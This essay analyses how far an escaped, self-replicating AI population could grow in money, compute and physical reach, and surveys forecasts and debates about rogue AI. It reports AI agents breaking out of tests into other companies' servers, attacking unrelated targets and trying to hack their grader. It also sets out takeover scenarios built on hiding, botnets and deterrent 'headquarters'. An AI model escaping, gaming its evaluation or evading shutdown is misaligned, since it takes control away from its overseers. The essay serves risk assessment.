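# How Powerful Could Escaped, Self-Replicating AI Become? Limits on Money, Computing Hardware and Physical Reach

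## Rogue AI populations and what it means to be militarily significant

A rogue AI population is the set of all running copies of AI systems that no person or organisation controls. The concern is with general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk of escaping human control. Within months, AI agents (systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision) had broken out of test environments and into other companies' servers. Whether an uncontrolled population could matter in a war depends on how many copies could run at once and how much money, hardware and physical reach they could get.

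### Models, weights and copies

A model is a program that a developer trains by running a huge amount of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until its outputs are useful. A computer needs the file containing the weights to run the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and each running copy is an instance. A developer can run as many instances as its chips allow. OpenAI ran hundreds at once in a single security test, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

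Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. To do this, it has to move both its weights and its harness, the ordinary software through which the model issues commands, reads files and uses the internet. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that some models managed this in a laboratory network where Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had planted weaknesses for them to find. The weights are harder to move because of their size. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who commented on the test, described sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine. That is a lot of traffic to hide, even though it would fit on a pocket drive.

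A copy of an AI system could end up outside anyone's control because it escaped, was stolen, or was deliberately set loose. In an escape, the system moves its weights to machines that its developer does not control. In a theft, a person or a government copies the weights, and the copies turn rogue only if the thief later loses control of them. Setting a model loose requires no intrusion, because anyone can download the weights of the many open-weight models that developers publish. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus from the University of Toronto and partner institutions that uses such models to take over computers, then runs inference on the captured machines' own chips. The models' built-in safeguards are a weak barrier. Chris Canal, who heads the model-testing company EquiStamp, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that basically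 any published technique for removing them works.

People who launch a self-copying system may well want to keep control of it. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider copies that all pay into one shared wallet, which lets the developer collect the proceeds and cut off the funds. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones. However harmful they are, copies controlled this way are not part of the rogue population until their owner disappears, loses interest or gives up the means of stopping them.

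### What has happened so far

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts the incidents and fears of the past year into four types:

- breaking in, which is unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system
- breaking out, where an agent leaves the confined environment in which its developer placed it
- full escape, which would put a working copy, weights included, on machines beyond the developer's control
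- insider infiltration, in which an AI system would exploit a trusted position inside an organisation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hindustan Times, *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet*). Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) also lists break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's agents. Sourbut wrote in October that full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

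A breakout falls short of a full escape because the commands an agent issues usually run on a different machine from the one that holds the weights. An agent can therefore reach the open internet while the model stays in the developer's data centre, where the developer can switch it off. Only a full escape, a theft or a deliberate release would start a rogue population.

Some experts dislike the word "rogue." Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent cheated to do what its makers had asked. A legal scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire objects that the word excuses companies by implying they could have done nothing. These are fair points about motive and blame, but they don't affect the question of size, since a population that keeps pursuing a task somebody once set is just as hard to deal with if nobody can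 call it off.

### Four levels of military significance

"Militarily significant" can mean anything from a costly annoyance to the fall of a government, and people who argue about rogue AI often have different points on that range in mind. Four levels keep them apart:

1. **Criminal nuisance.** The population commits fraud, theft and sabotage that police and security companies can handle as ordinary crime.
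2. **Disruption of a state's infrastructure.** Power, payments, transport or communications fail across much of a country, for long enough that the government has to treat it as a national emergency.
3. **Sustained conflict with a state.** The population keeps up damaging attacks for months or years while a government is trying to destroy it.
4. **Defeat of states.** The population can force governments to give in, or can end their ability to govern.

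Mirai is a good benchmark for the lowest level. Criminals built this botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one controller, from home routers and internet-connected cameras. In 2016 they used it to attack Sony's PlayStation Network, and the attack also disrupted Dyn, a company that directed much of America's web traffic. Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and others went offline for many users in the United States and parts of Europe. Engadget reports that Sony estimated its loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue. The outage was brief and did not endanger any government.

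The closest thing to a benchmark for infrastructure is a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, at a cost that might run to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). That sum alone would not place an attack at this level, which differs from the one below in the breadth and duration of the disruption. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from ordinary cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year and still calls it largely manageable, because the losses fall on a great many victims who mostly recover. Disruption at a prominent organization is not enough either. In November 2026 a router installation disrupted the US aviation regulator and a software bug hit JPMorgan Chase. Neither incident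 involved an attacker, and both fell well short of a national emergency.

The cost of sustained conflict is easier to estimate, because armed groups have already sustained it. Insight Threat Intel cites a 2025 United Nations estimate that Al-Shabaab, the Islamist group fighting Somalia's government, takes in $100 million to $200 million a year, chiefly from taxation, control of trade routes and smuggling. *Al-Shabaab revenue hits $200m annually, report finds* (Mataan, 2025) attributes the same range to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Somalia's military budget for 2025 was $199 million, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending worldwide. The insurgents and the state therefore have budgets of about the same size, and the insurgents have been gaining ground. However, foreign governments have long backed Somalia's forces, and SIPRI counts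 military aid in the donor's budget. Guyana, a small state arming against a possible attack by Venezuela, spent $248 million. Operating at this level therefore costs human groups roughly a few hundred million dollars a year.

The same money might buy less for a rogue AI population. Al-Shabaab raises revenue well beyond the territory it holds, as the Africa Center notes, but its extortion works because armed men back it up. A rogue population with $200 million would have al-Shabaab's budget but no fighters, so it would have to hire, persuade or build whatever force it used.

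Defeating a state takes far more money. Russia spent an estimated $190 billion on its military in 2025 and did not defeat Ukraine, which spent an estimated $84.1 billion, or 40 per cent of its economic output. Ukraine's budget was more than 400 times the top of the UN's range for al-Shabaab's income. The United States spent $954 billion and the world $2,887 billion. These are the costs of conventional forces, though. If a rogue population had a weapon that did great harm for little money, its budget would no longer indicate its military level. Much of the disagreement about small rogue populations is over whether they could get such a weapon.

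### How a population grows, and where it stops

A simple model from population biology covers the rest. Let N be the number of running copies. Let b be the birth rate, the number of new copies that each existing copy sets up per week, and let r be the removal rate, the share of copies that people find and shut down per week. Then the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − r) × N

If the birth rate b is larger than the removal rate r and both stay constant, the population grows exponentially. With a birth rate of 10 per cent a week and a removal rate of 4 per cent (invented numbers, like all those in the examples below), it doubles about every twelve weeks. If r is larger, the population dies out. Qu and colleagues likewise state that an agent's lineage persists when copies appear faster than they are taken down.

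Even with b above r, a very small population can die out by chance. In the standard theory of such processes, the chance of eventual extinction is (r/b) raised to the power of the starting number of copies. At the rates above, that chance is 40 per cent for a single copy and about 1 per cent for five. These figures assume that copies are lost independently. One software patch or closed account could remove many together, so a young population's real chance of extinction is probably higher.

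Birth rates cannot stay constant, and money shows why. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding once its expected revenue covers its costs, which include inference, outside tools, rented machines, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Copying takes a surplus on top of that. If each copy puts its whole surplus into new copies, then

b = (income per copy − running cost per copy) ÷ cost of setting up a new copy

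Suppose a copy earns $300 a week, costs $200 a week to run, and needs $1,000 to set up another. The birth rate is then 10 per cent a week. The first copies take the easiest and best-paid work, and later ones compete for what remains, both with earlier copies and with lawful AI services that offer the same work. Platforms also change their rules, and profitable openings close as others find them. If income drops to $240 a week, the birth rate falls to 4 per cent, equal to the removal rate, and growth stops even though every copy still earns more than it spends.

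Hardware also makes it harder for a population to keep growing. A population that rents its machines bids against every other customer for the same scarce chips, which raises its running costs and the cost of each new copy. One that hijacks machines will use up the badly protected ones first, leaving the hardened ones. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that misbehaving agents will have a hard time against hardened devices.

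The absolute ceiling is the size at which new copies no longer outnumber those lost. In the simplest version the birth rate falls in a straight line from its starting value b₀ to zero at some number of copies M, where the income and hardware within reach would run out even if nobody removed anything. The ceiling is then

N* = M × (1 − r/b₀)

With M at one million, a starting birth rate of 10 per cent a week and a removal rate of 4 per cent a week, the population levels off at 600,000 copies. Doubling the removal rate to 8 per cent cuts that to 200,000, and at 10 per cent no population survives. Defenders can therefore greatly reduce a population without catching most of it in any one week.

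In practice, the ceilings would change. Cheaper inference would raise M, as would agents learning new ways to earn money. A large population might be removed faster because it draws attention, or more slowly if it overwhelms the people hunting it. Copies are also harder to count than the formula makes it seem. Bailey points out that in Anthropic's recent experiments with self-spreading models, a single model was split across several weak devices, so a count of infected devices can greatly overstate the number of working instances.

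The relative ceiling is the largest share of the world's AI capability that a rogue population could hold against companies and governments. Capability is hard to measure directly, so it is often approximated by computing power, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip (H100-equivalents). A population can grow quickly while its share shrinks. If it starts with 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power and doubles its holdings every year while lawful developers triple theirs, after three years it will have eight times as much computing power, but its share will have fallen to about 0.3 per cent. The compute penalty is the disadvantage of having far less computing power than lawful developers, and it matters because the defenders use AI too.

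Three positions on rogue populations differ over how high these two ceilings are and how much they matter. The most alarmed position is that a rogue population could earn money, copy itself and improve itself until it rivalled states, which requires both ceilings to be high. A more sceptical position is that it would survive in the corners of the internet but fall steadily behind lawful AI, so its relative ceiling would be low however many copies it ran. The third position is that a rogue population could be dangerous while still small, because some kinds of catastrophic harm take few copies and little money.

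## The case that a rogue population could come to rival states

The most alarmed position is based on how many AI systems could run at once. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that can train a model as capable as a human worker can then run an enormous number of copies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, whereas earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence that would outwit humanity.

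### Karnofsky's population argument

Karnofsky imagines a system, arriving around 2036, that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Using a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Then

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

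which is about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. The result depends heavily on the inputs: if a copy cost ten times as much to run, there would be 30 million.

By Karnofsky's comparison, several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If anything, these headcounts understate the labour, because a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year and a copy can work all of them. At that rate, 300 million copies would work as many hours as more than a billion full-time employees.

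The copies could grow beyond their first-year numbers by earning money to rent more hardware and by researching ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies and a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. He argues that software could be dangerous even without bodies. By comparison, he says, we would be right to worry if another planet held a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, about as numerous as ours, who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

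### Company AI and escaped AI

Nearly all of these numbers apply to AI inside the company that built it. An H100 chip does at most about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so 300 million of Karnofsky's copies would need around 30 million H100s running at full capacity. A developer that had trained the model in a year would already control about that much hardware, but an escaped copy would start with only a machine or two.

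The same goes for a more recent version of the argument. In January 2026 Dario Amodei predicted that by about 2027 a single computer cluster could run millions of AI instances at superhuman speed, as Fortune (2026) reported. He compared them to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, with "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes systems that could direct people, order materials and run experiments remotely. But the clusters would belong to AI companies, which could turn them off.

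Karnofsky argues that to avoid being switched off, AI systems that turned against people would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers, and eventually factories, without interference. Human allies might own it on their behalf, or a government might agree to shelter it. The AI systems might also secretly use their own developer's servers while appearing to work as normal. They could use their earnings to expand the headquarters until they could do so much damage that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. On this account, a rogue population could rival states without conquering any, because deterrence would be enough to protect it while it grew.

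Karnofsky also considers how a single escaped AI might multiply into a population that rivals states. If people had built human-level AI but deliberately ran very little of it, the world would be full of computing power that an escaped copy could put to better use than its owners did. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One copy could break into a few servers, recruit some people and multiply with little competition.

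Developers have since done the opposite and run their models on as much hardware as they can get. An escaped copy today would have to compete for chips and customers with a far larger population of lawful copies. Karnofsky's main scenario allows for widespread company AI, but it assumes that AI systems everywhere, including those working for people, coordinate against humanity. Without that assumption, most of the 300 million copies would be on the defenders' side.

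### Amodei's botnet forecast

Amodei's more recent warning, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is that a swarm of escaped AI agents could take over the internet. The warning is more conditional than most headlines about it. Amodei describes a "worry" about what a swarm could do if it were about as misaligned as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face but more capable. His window of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

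Amodei gives two reasons for the short timescale. The first is that progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build its successors. The second is the behavior of the OpenAI agents, which attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Karnofsky had to assume that copies would cooperate, and these agents provided a small example of such cooperation.

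Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives a more ordinary explanation in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. He says the agents communicated because they were rewarded for it. But escaped copies would keep the habits they learned in training.

The forecast is weakest on how the takeover would happen. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few specifics, and that OpenAI had switched off its agents' safety classifiers for the test in question. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that seizing the entire internet is nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, replied in effect that attackers wouldn't need the entire internet. A swarm could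 do many billions of dollars of damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. Damage on that scale has already happened by accident. In 2024, a single faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial companies around the world.

Damage of this kind would reach the second level of military significance, disruption of a state's infrastructure. To go further, a population would have to survive the response and keep growing, which is why the word "persistent" matters in Amodei's forecast. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that an AI botnet has a "leash" that ordinary botnets lack, because it needs a model and the computing power to run it. In October, Anthropic answered part of this objection with experiments on running small models on hijacked household devices, which would have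 no central point to shut off. However, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than 2 million devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with combined computing power equal to at most about 40 H100s. On Karnofsky's assumptions, 40 H100s would run about 400 human-level workers.

A population stuck at that level would be hard to eliminate but far too weak to rival a state. Anthropic suggested that such models might escape that limit by breaking into data centres and using the much more powerful chips there. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), thought autonomous spread was reasonable to consider but warned against treating the scenario as a prediction.

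### Ånestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline

The most detailed attempt to put dates and numbers on a growing rogue population is a work of fiction, Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025). It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project in which an imaginary company called OpenBrain builds ever stronger systems named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In Ånestrand's version, copies start to spread beyond anyone's control in mid-2026.

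In this version, the first AI capable of surviving on its own appears in early 2026, and the wave begins about six months later, when a developer publishes the weights of a capable enough model. Some people run it carelessly. Others launch copies on purpose, with cryptocurrency to get them started. By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running, which Ånestrand divides by goal:

- 70 per cent earn money
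- 20 per cent carry out cyberwarfare, starting with resources from states
- 7 per cent have miscellaneous aims, from helping people to spreading a message
- 3 per cent are trying to cause destruction

In Ånestrand's scenario, China steals Agent-2 in early 2027, both superpowers use it for cyberwarfare, and its weights leak. Most rogue copies switch to the stronger model. The number of rogue copies grows from 100,000 in November 2026 to about a million by about April, doubling every six or seven weeks, and then much more slowly to 1.7 million by mid-2027. Growth would slow like this near an absolute ceiling, and one of Ånestrand's supporting analyses, the "Rogue AI Count Forecast", includes such a saturation level.

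Some of these copies may not count as rogue in the sense used here. Ånestrand includes money-making copies that still pay their earnings to whoever launched them, on the grounds that nobody can control them any longer. But their owners may have kept a way to stop them, and a state would have good reason to keep control of its own cyberweapons.

In the real November 2026, the known rogue population was zero. In October, Anthropic said it had not yet seen a full rogue replicator, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, and Sourbut still called full escape hypothetical. A few hidden copies could have gone unnoticed, but Ånestrand's 100,000 would have been harder to miss, because some 3,000 of them would be trying to do harm. Even in the story, the public learns of the first wave and briefly panics.

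Ånestrand was closer to right about capability. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that Palisade Research's laboratory test, published on 7 May 2026, was the first to show a model replicating itself from start to finish, although the researchers had told the models to do it. But no self-sustaining population followed from that test or from agents' break-ins at real organisations, three of which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The delay suggests that getting from a laboratory success to a self-sustaining population is harder than Ånestrand's timeline assumes. It doesn't refute the mechanism, though, and Anthropic expects small models to get much better at replication soon.

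Even if the numbers had come true, they would fall well short of Karnofsky's 300 million. When a reader suggested in the comments on the *AI 2027* timeline that Ånestrand had underestimated the effects of rogue AI, Ånestrand replied that models at roughly human level are so large that the rogue population could reach "a few million instances at most". Three million copies would be 1 per cent of Karnofsky's figure and less than a tenth of a per cent of the world's working-age population. That is still at least ten times the staff of Google, by Karnofsky's comparison, and would make a formidable criminal organisation or intelligence service. But a population of that size could not win by outnumbering people, so it would need much better minds or weapons that do not require numbers.

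In Ånestrand's story *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, greater capability lets rogue AIs rival states. Ånestrand calls the rogue AIs of mid-2026 "too dumb to be a major concern", but in October 2027 the far more capable Agent-4 escapes from OpenBrain and starts building its successor, Agent-5. The United States and China cooperate and have more resources, yet they settle with Agent-5 and grant it territory in space because a fight could destroy both sides. This is the headquarters argument again, with deterrence protecting a population that would probably lose a war.

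The post also compares earlier stories of AI escape. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, the escaped copies work with copies still inside the company, so most of the research happens on the company's own chips. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, the AI captures a billion devices. In *AI and Leviathan*, shortages of data and computing power hold AI back, and the rogue systems are only one of many sources of disorder. The stories in which the AI wins depend heavily on giving it a huge supply of hardware early on, though none of them is evidence about what would really happen.

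### What the argument needs

For a rogue population to grow from a few escaped copies into a rival of states, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Copies keep earning more than they cost as their numbers grow into the millions. Start-up money from a human sponsor pays only for the first generations.

2. The population gets large numbers of data-centre chips. Weak household devices can keep it alive, but they provide too little computing power to rival a state.

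3. Governments and companies remove copies more slowly than new ones appear. Ånestrand assumes that a complete purge would mean shutting down most data centres, which governments find too costly. An exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, which RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes, gives some support to the idea of a slow response. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

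4. The population keeps up with lawful AI despite the compute penalty, or lawful AI joins it. Ånestrand's early rogue copies can only fine-tune themselves and improve their harnesses. Agent-4 does better largely because a company paid to build it.

5. The copies act together. The Hugging Face agents did so, but they shared a task and a developer. A population divided among Ånestrand's four kinds of goal would have much less reason to.

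6. Work done over the internet turns into physical force, or into a threat serious enough to deter an attack. Karnofsky relies on human allies, robots and new weapons for this. Ånestrand points out that the stories of quick takeover assume advanced robotics from the start.

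## The case that it would survive but fall behind

A rogue population that earned money and kept copying itself would still compete with companies that own or rent millions of chips and keep adding more. Sceptics argue that, because of this gap in computing power, any surviving copies would matter less each year.

### The 2024 debate

AI safety researchers debated this on an internet forum in 2024. The debate began with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), which took the alarmed side. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, thought the world would pass a point of no return once somebody released or leaked a model that could earn enough to cover its own costs, copy itself and adapt to avoid shutdown. Anyone could download the model again after a purge, and one surviving copy could restart the spread.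 Segerie expected the number of copies to level off, as with an endemic virus, but selection to favour those that resisted shutdown and gained power. If AI systems became that adaptable, Segerie put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60 per cent.

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, replied that escaped agents would be too busy surviving at the fringes of society, where they would constantly have to fight off attempts to find them. They would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading developers were improving their own models, with far less hardware. Ngo thought that agents could overcome this compute penalty only if they were extremely good at replication or self-improvement, or if lawful development slowed greatly. A superintelligence might manage it, but a model around human level or slightly above would not. Ngo was more worried about the millions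 of models that people would be running on purpose, some of them misaligned and already trusted with sensitive work such as AI research.

In Ngo's view, being large would not solve the problem. A population of AI copies spending millions of dollars on computing power would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and the authorities would have many ways to detect it. Ngo thought the authorities would struggle to stop the crimes but could fairly easily stop the copies from spending the proceeds on chips.

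Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disagreed with that last point, arguing that roughly human-level rogue AI might survive even a concerted worldwide effort to shut it down. Many GPUs (the chips that run most AI) are scattered around the world, and there are few checks on who buys or rents them, so keeping all of them from a population of rogue AIs with money would take an enormous effort. Governments have also found insurgencies and hacker networks very hard to eliminate completely.

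But Wijk did not claim that rogue AI could hold 5 per cent or more of all GPUs, or that surviving would by itself let it take over or do significant damage. Wijk agreed with Ngo that it would be surprising if rogue agents could compete with lawful developers, unless a slowdown or some other obstacle held those developers back. The rogue agents' position would probably get worse over time as the world took more care over who received newer and better chips.

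The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. Five per cent of that would have been 800,000, more than Elon Musk's company xAI was using at the time. A rogue population could have far less than 5 per cent and still run thousands of copies.

Ngo and Wijk could both be right, since Wijk doubts that defenders can push the absolute ceiling to zero, while Ngo thinks the relative ceiling is low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepted that the compute penalty was probably a real problem for rogue AI but thought it less decisive than Ngo did. Copies of the AI could supply huge amounts of fairly skilled labour, which no criminal group has ever had, and he did not know whether that would favour attackers or defenders.

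### Hiding, improving and gathering resources

The compute penalty is worse if a rogue population cannot use all its computing power to catch up. Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, describes a rogue AI as an AI startup with extra burdens. He argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that it has three jobs that interfere with each other. It has to hide from people and other AI systems, improve itself so that it doesn't fall behind, and build up money, computing power, robots and allies. Large training runs and large purchases both make it easier to spot, and effort spent gathering resources can't go into research. The AI could do the jobs one at a time, but that would take longer, and its competitors would keep improving in the meantime.

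The growth model can illustrate this conflict between copying and research. In the earlier example, each copy spent its whole surplus of $100 a week on new copies. If it puts half into research instead, the starting birth rate drops from 10 to 5 per cent a week, and the absolute ceiling falls from 600,000 copies to 200,000. A population of that size would spend about $8 million a week on research, or a little over $400 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. On these invented numbers, the population would be two thirds smaller, and its research budget would be about 1 per cent of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure at that rate.

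A commenter disputed Turchin's claim that large training runs are hard to keep secret, arguing that outsiders know nothing about the runs of several smaller AI companies. Turchin granted the point but replied that the data centre's supplier presumably knows the customer. The customer could be a front company, though, which weakens the reply. Even if nobody were looking for it, a population would still face the conflict between research and growth.

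### How fast the gap would widen

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a fourfold increase each year. The world's total stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry during 2026. Its November spending figures fit that forecast, with Anthropic's spending on computing growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

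Suppose a rogue population starts with 17,000 H100-equivalents, 1 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and doubles its holdings every year. Each year, the leading developer quadruples its own computing power and the world total triples.

| Years from start | Rogue population (H100-equivalents) | Leading developer (H100-equivalents) | Rogue holdings compared with developer's | Rogue share of world total |
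|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,000 | 1.7 million | 1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 34,000 | 6.8 million | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 68,000 | 27 million | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 136,000 | 109 million | 0.13% | 0.03% |

After three years the population is eight times as large, but relative to the developer it is only an eighth of its starting size. The later rows probably overstate the developer's growth. Epoch AI points out that the biggest companies will soon be unable to keep growing by taking market share from others. After that, fourfold annual growth would require investment in AI hardware to more than double every year, from a level already near $1 trillion. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the developer slowed to that rate, a population that doubled every year would still shrink by a fifth annually relative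 to the developer.

The assumption of yearly doubling matters more. A young population could grow much faster than that. Ånestrand's fictional one doubled every six or seven weeks at first, far faster than any developer adds chips, so its share of the world's AI would have risen steeply. The share peaks when the population's growth slows to the growth rate of lawful AI. If lawful AI grows at a rate g per week, the growth model puts that point at

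N = M × (1 − (r + g)/b₀)

Quadrupling in a year is about 2.7 per cent growth a week. With the original birth and removal rates, the population's share peaks when it reaches about 330,000 copies, a little over half the absolute ceiling. The population keeps growing for a while after that, but its share falls.

The weak point of this calculation is that it holds M fixed. M depends on the income and hardware within the population's reach, and both could grow along with the AI industry. If a constant fraction of the world's chips stayed badly guarded or open to any paying customer, a population running on those chips could keep its share indefinitely. The sceptical case therefore works only if that fraction shrinks, either because controls on new chips get tighter, as Wijk predicts, or for some other reason.

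Hijacking ordinary devices would not make up the difference. At the ratio of devices to computing power in Anthropic's estimate for the Kimwolf botnet, matching what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would take about 85 billion household devices.

Counts of H100-equivalents probably also understate the developers' lead in useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A population of escaped AIs stuck with older chips would miss much of that gain.

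### The cost of a new model

A population that wanted to keep up by its own efforts would have to train new models. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, then

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹² seconds

or about 40,000 years on a single chip. A company could do the run in a year with 40,000 H100s or in three months with 160,000. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the bill comes to about $700 million. A botnet like Kimwolf, with the power of 40 H100s, would need a thousand years, even if its devices could work together as smoothly as chips in a data centre, which they can't.

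Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, and matching the leading models has become harder since. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. An AI population whose income only doubled every year would find each new generation of models harder to afford. Besides training runs, developers also pay for computing power to run experiments and serve customers. An income of $200 million a year, the top of the UN's range for al-Shabaab, would cover less than two days of Anthropic's spending on computing.

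Rogue copies can improve more cheaply by fine-tuning the model they already have, or by writing a better harness for it, as Ånestrand's early copies did. These methods can make a model noticeably more useful, but lawful developers also use them and start from better models.

### How soon a stolen model would be out of date

A stolen model loses its commercial value quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the price of its work fell ninefold in a year, the copy that earned $300 a week and cost $200 to run would earn $33 a week. Wages for finished work might not fall as fast as the cost of running a model, but a drop of a third would still leave this copy with nothing to pay for new ones. It would have to find cheaper ways to run, switch to a newer model, or turn to income that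 doesn't depend on offering good value, such as theft and fraud.

The leading models are also improving faster. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research, based on about eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If that pace continues, a model stolen today will fall about as far behind in six months as it would once have fallen in a year. The assessment also covered three new models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released, so a thief who got only the weights of a public model may start behind.

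METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This suggests that ideas matter as well as chips. Rogue copies can have ideas, but the compute penalty still applies to them, because the AI systems that help with research need chips to run on, and so do the experiments that test their suggestions. A developer with a hundred times the hardware can run roughly a hundred times as many AI research assistants, so its hardware gives it a greater advantage in developing ideas as AI does more of the research.

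The size of the effect is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 times or 3 times, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Infobae notes that Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust much of the assessment without being able to check it. Even a speed-up of 1.3 times would make the sceptical case somewhat stronger than it was in 2024. METR saw no clear obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. If that happened inside a company first, a rogue population running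 an older model would have very little chance of catching up.

### Ways the gap might close

All of this assumes that developers don't slow down. Greenblatt mainly worried that people might want to slow down because AI was proving dangerous, and that rogue copies would carry on anyway. A government can find and regulate the staff a lawful project needs, but a mostly autonomous project doesn't need staff. Greenblatt guessed that having quite powerful AI in the wild could make a serious attempt to slow down 20 per cent less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate on a pause could also suppress rogue agents. Greenblatt thought this was likely, at perhaps 60 per cent, but not likely enough to be reassuring.

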